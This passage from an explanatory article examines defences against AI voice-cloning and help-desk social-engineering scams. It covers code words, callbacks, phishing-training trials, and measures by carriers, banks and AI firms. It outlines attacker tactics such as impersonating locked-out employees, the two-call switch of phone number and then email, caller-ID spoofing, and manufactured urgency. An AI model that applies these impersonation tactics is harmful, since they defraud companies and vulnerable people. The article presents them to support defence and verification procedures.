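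His readers were less impressed. One pointed out that the code identifies whoever has Bob's phone, who may not be Bob. Another imagined Bob calling from an unknown number because a thief had taken his phone and everything else he had. Rotating codes address Tobac's worry about leaks, and nobody has to memorise them, but a relative who has lost a phone in an accident is no better off than one who has forgotten a word. The codes are safer than her texted-word check against a SIM swap, which doesn't move the key to the criminal's phone. But everyone must install an app and scan the code beforehand, and a family that hasn't got round to choosing a word seems unlikely to do that.

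### Code words at work

The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends verification codes for coworkers too, especially for financial requests, and says each group should have its own. A workplace has more trouble keeping such a secret. If n people know a word and each has an independent chance p of leaking it during a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 2% chance of leaking the code word in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 10% for a family of five and about 64% for a department of fifty. People who leave the company still know the word, so someone has to replace it and tell everyone who remains.

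Employees also have less need of a code word, because a callback usually works and the CFO is unlikely to be in an emergency that prevents one. Neither a callback nor a correct code word can reveal that a fraudster has fooled the real CFO. A shared word might be useful to a few colleagues who meet in person and approve large transfers, but a whole department can more easily call the number on file, which involves no secret to leak.

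## What can organisations do, and where does individual vigilance run out?

A callback protects a company only if the employee makes it. Much of Tobac's advice to organisations therefore aims to make the check routine, so nobody has to decide during a call whether to be suspicious. She starts with the requests staff actually receive. She told Eveline Oehrlich, host of the podcast *Humans of DevOps*, that companies ask her to train help desks and customer service teams who keep getting requests to change the email address on an account. Granting one can give a thief control of the account.

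Tobac objects to the advice "don't click anything". On 8th Layer Insights she said that most people must click, download and reply to do their jobs, and that someone who stays safe by never checking email might be fired. She considers it a technical failure if a click does serious damage and no software blocks it or raises an alarm. She wants people to save their caution for sensitive actions.

Tobac also teaches people to notice urgency and appeals to authority. In a *Hacker Conversations* interview with Townsend, she described posing as a colleague who needs information before boarding a plane, with aircraft noise from YouTube in the background. She said this works about half the time. Making her targets laugh also works well, but she doesn't want people to become wary of anyone funny, because she thinks that would be a worse way to live.

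Tobac wants the check in the written procedure because employees can be too rushed to notice a warning sign. Oehrlich brought up a service worker who had read a customer's address to a caller, and suggested that frontline staff needed to think such requests through. Tobac corrected her, saying that the worker's team needs to change the protocol "because we have to take the pressure off of individuals". A written rule also makes it easier to refuse a senior caller, since the employee can blame the policy.

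The verification rule has to cover everyone, because one careful employee may only divert the attacker to a colleague. Tobac told Long in *Hacker Q&A with Rachel Tobac* that if someone keeps asking who she is, she hangs up and tries another employee.

### The locked-out employee

Help desks are an obvious target because they exist to let people back into their accounts. Lyons (2025), in *Ex-NSA bad-guy hunter listened to Scattered Spider’s fake help-desk calls*, describes a call to a large US retailer from a Scattered Spider member who claimed to be an employee locked out of his accounts. A former NSA analyst rated his performance highly. If the agent resets the password and the MFA, the caller can log in as the employee without breaking any software.

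The publicly reported victims of this approach in 2025 include Marks & Spencer, Co-op, Harrods, Adidas and Qantas, according to Arsen's *AI Voice Phishing Is Targeting IT Help Desks*. Push Security's *Scattered Spider defending against help desk scams* reports that Marks & Spencer lost £300 million in profits. SecurityWeek's *Help Desk at Risk* reports that Scattered Spider moved on to insurers and airlines, then slowed noticeably after British authorities arrested four suspects in July 2025.

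The arrests didn't end the problem. CrowdStrike counted about twice as many break-ins by phone in the first half of 2026 as in late 2025, according to Hoxhunt's *Vishing Attacks Training*. Arsen cites a 2026 Mandiant report in which phone deception was the second most common way into an organisation, at 11% of cases. All these companies sell security products or training, so they benefit when people are alarmed, but CrowdStrike and Mandiant also investigate break-ins.

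Some criminals instead ring employees and pose as their company's help desk. Threatcop reports that a campaign of such calls to employees of shops, hotels and financial firms began in February 2026. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) relays a similar account from early 2025, in which callers talked employees into approving a doctored version of a legitimate application. A procedure that only the help desk follows would miss these calls. The employees would have needed to hang up and ring the help desk themselves.

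An agent who takes a reset call can check the caller in several ways, but the traditional ones are poor. Imber (2026) notes in *Your Service Desk Agents Can’t Out-Talk an AI* that companies have long trained agents to listen for warning signs. Chris Rozum, a call-centre consultant, told CXM (2026) that asking an agent to catch a clone during a live call is "an impossible request", which fits the listening experiments. The displayed number doesn't prove who is calling either, because callers can spoof it.

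Personal questions are no better. Tobac told Townsend that when a bank asks for a date of birth and home address, for example, she can get both from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers* adds that criminals can find the answers in breached data and on social media. Tobac told Oehrlich that a bank hired her company to try to rob test accounts that its support staff believed were real, and that the team took money from two out of three.

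Tobac recommends that the agent send a word or code to the phone number on file and ask the caller to read it back. This is the same as the texted-word check, so it is also vulnerable to a SIM swap. Customers should read out such a code only on calls they placed to a number they already trust.

A locked-out employee may really have lost the phone, and criminals exploit this. Arsen says a lost phone is a typical excuse, and that callers also impersonate employees whose automatic email replies say they are on leave. Tobac described a version in two calls. In the first, the attacker reports a lost phone and has the number on the account changed. In the second, the attacker asks to change the email address and receives any code the company sends, so the code protects the account only if the company has a safe rule for changing the number.

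When a caller reports a lost phone, the agent needs a check that doesn't go through that phone. The agent could ring the employee's manager on the number in the company directory, or ask the caller to come to the office with identification. If nobody can confirm the request, the caller has to wait. The delay will annoy a genuine employee, perhaps for an afternoon, but it will harm the company much less than a break-in like the one at Marks & Spencer.

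Agents will find it hard to impose that wait if their employer grades them on how quickly they finish calls. Google Cloud advises companies to stop using speed targets for identity requests and to reward agents for following the checks. Agents also need to see each other's work. Arsen describes attackers who get one agent to reset MFA, then call back and ask a second agent for the password. Each request may look ordinary to an agent who doesn't know about the other.

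Google Cloud and Tobac both recommend security keys, small physical devices that people use to log in. A caller can talk someone into reading out a code, but a key produces nothing to read out, and it won't log its owner in to a fake website. Tobac's example is the 2020 Twitter break-in, in which an attacker posing as IT support took over an employee's login and posted from the accounts of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. Twitter then switched to keys. But keys don't protect the process for resetting a login, so an attacker with a good story could still persuade the help desk to register a new key.

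### Does training change what people do?

Tobac has a financial interest in her advice to organisations. Assured (2022) describes her company's business as training, workshops and security protocols, and she also sells training videos. When Long asked what one thing companies could do to make her life harder, she said to train their employees and give her hoops to jump through. She told Oehrlich that more than 160 companies asked for demonstrations of the videos in the first three weeks. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the videos reduce successful attacks.

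Trials of ordinary security training have had discouraging results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer randomly assigned them to five groups and sent them a fake phishing email each month for eight months in 2023, using ten different messages in all. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and an error message in the fifth, the control group.

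The trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The message mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The study also found no link between how recently people had completed their compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

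Averaged over the ten messages, the control group clicked about 13.8% of the time and the trained groups about 12.0%. If an attacker needs only one login and sends such a message to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 95% without the training and 92% with it.

The effect was weak partly because few people took in the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who were offered one and didn't finish. That could mean the lesson works, or that more careful people finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished the non-interactive pages did no better, but they leave the question open.

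Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, got a similar result at an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees to a video course, the same course plus exercises, or no training until after the test. The trained employees clicked on 10.5% of the fake emails and the untrained on 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The title slightly overstates the evidence, because the untrained group had only 462 people. That leaves a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego.

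Earlier trials support this. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that training people after they clicked was ineffective and could backfire. The later *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found a benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the training material. It concluded that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge.

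These trials don't test Tobac's main rule. They record whether someone clicks a link, which she says people can't avoid doing at work, but not whether a finance employee rings the CFO before wiring money or an agent refuses to reset a password until a manager confirms the request. An employer could also rely much less on what staff remember from a course by building that second check into the software, so that the reset button doesn't work until the agent has recorded the callback.

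But the trials shouldn't reassure Tobac either. If people close a training page within ten seconds, they won't learn a verification rule from it, and a lack of attention would make them skip callbacks as well as click on links.

One study gives modest support to her preference for telling people what to do. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked once were more likely to click the next time, mostly because some people are consistently more prone to it. Clicking and seeing the training page seemed to add 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the risk. That added risk largely disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious messages, and rose slightly when the page pointed out the clues in the email. But each page accompanied a different fake email,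 so the emails may explain the difference.

Reporting also lets one alert employee protect others. Tobac tells staff to report suspicious messages quickly instead of just deleting them. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported the fake email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the group. Similarly, when a caller tries one help desk agent after another, the first agent to refuse him could warn the rest.

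Trials with phone calls are scarcer. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls made with AI or human voices. Overall, 16.5% complied, and up to 36% said they would or might comply when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The participants weren't on a real call with real money at stake, and the researchers didn't train anyone. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), AI callers rang volunteers who had received different amounts of warning. The same set-up could easily test Tobac's rule by comparing people told to listen carefully with people told to hang up and call back.

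### Who has to be vigilant?

Advice to individuals is also unfair, because it places the greatest burden on the people least able to follow it. A finance employee can have a written procedure, a company directory and a colleague at the next desk. Susan Monahan, the 81-year-old in the bail scam, had only a fake lawyer on the phone. In the DeStefano and Montana kidnapping calls, bystanders called for help. Someone who lives alone has no one to do that, and may have fewer relatives to try if the first doesn't answer.

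The advice also assumes that people can stop and think just when the caller is working hardest to prevent it. In the *60 Minutes* demonstration, Elizabeth noticed that the cloned voice sounded strange but still read out the passport number.

Cheap automation may make this worse. Heiding and colleagues estimate that phone scams run by people are unprofitable at American wages, but that several AI voice models make them profitable. If so, criminals can afford to make many more calls, while the person who answers still has to do each check by hand. Townsend goes furthest, concluding that only training everybody to distrust everything would defeat social engineering, and that this would threaten society itself. Tobac's rule demands less than that, because she asks people to verify a caller only when the caller wants money, data or access. Most families get very few such requests, and sending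 a text takes seconds.

Tobac agrees with much of the criticism. "We can't blame people," she told Oehrlich, and she said companies have to take responsibility for updating their protocols. She also pointed out that individuals can't control how well the services they use protect their data. The main disagreement is over how much other institutions can do, and how soon.

### What AI firms, phone companies and banks can do

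Voice-cloning companies could confirm that a speaker has agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard. Their users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. A stronger check is to have the speaker record a specific statement, which a scammer can't take from an old video. That would stop casual misuse, but a determined criminal could switch to a company with weaker checks or run free software at home, and some people can imitate a voice without any software.

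Phone companies can make spoofing harder. Large American carriers have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN since 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller is entitled to use the number, and the receiving company checks it. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes a field experiment in which researchers placed fake scam calls to 3,000 people at a university. Spoofing the caller ID significantly increased the number who gave up their Social Security numbers.

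But the signature can get lost when a call crosses older network equipment, and it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. Tobac's spoofed call to Elizabeth went through two years after the requirement began, and in 2024 Tobac still described spoofing as quick and cheap. A criminal can also call from a genuine number and claim to be using a borrowed phone.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Such a delay would have helped in several of the cases described earlier. Deborah Del Mastro, for example, learned within hours of wiring the money that her daughter was safe. But the bank has to suspect fraud first, and a frightened customer may be following a scammer's instructions about what to tell it.

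Britain has also moved much of the loss from victims to banks. Since 7 October 2024, banks have normally had to reimburse people tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that holds the criminal's account has a reason to look for it. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves, which answers part of the fairness objection. Some banks argued that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, but that seems unlikely to matter much in a fake kidnapping, where the victim isn't thinking about refunds.

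The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK by consumers, very small businesses and charities. Monahan, who gave cash to a courier, and Del Mastro, who wired money to Mexico, wouldn't have been reimbursed under equivalent rules in the United States. A company the size of Arup wouldn't qualify either. Reimbursement also comes after the victim has been frightened, and it doesn't help with a stolen password or passport number.

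Tobac's proposals for sharing the work of vigilance with organisations mostly concern video. On 8th Layer Insights, she imagined someone asking OpenAI's video generator Sora for a long queue of people in the rain. The request breaks no rules, but if someone posted the video on election day with a false caption, it might persuade people not to vote. The AI company can't foresee every such use, and the social network sees the caption, so she said the two would have to collaborate. She expected platforms to need more human reviewers, because software struggles to judge intent. In Axios' October 2025 article *AI video apps are a scammer's goldmine*, she said the public also needs to know how believable AI video and audio have become. The same article noted that people could remove Sora's AI watermark.

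That collaboration could catch a fake video that thousands of people see. It wouldn't catch a scammer who phones a woman using a clone of her nephew's voice, because the call doesn't go through a social network and no reviewer hears it. The phone company might flag the number and the bank might hold the transfer, but if neither does, she still has to text her nephew to check that it was him.
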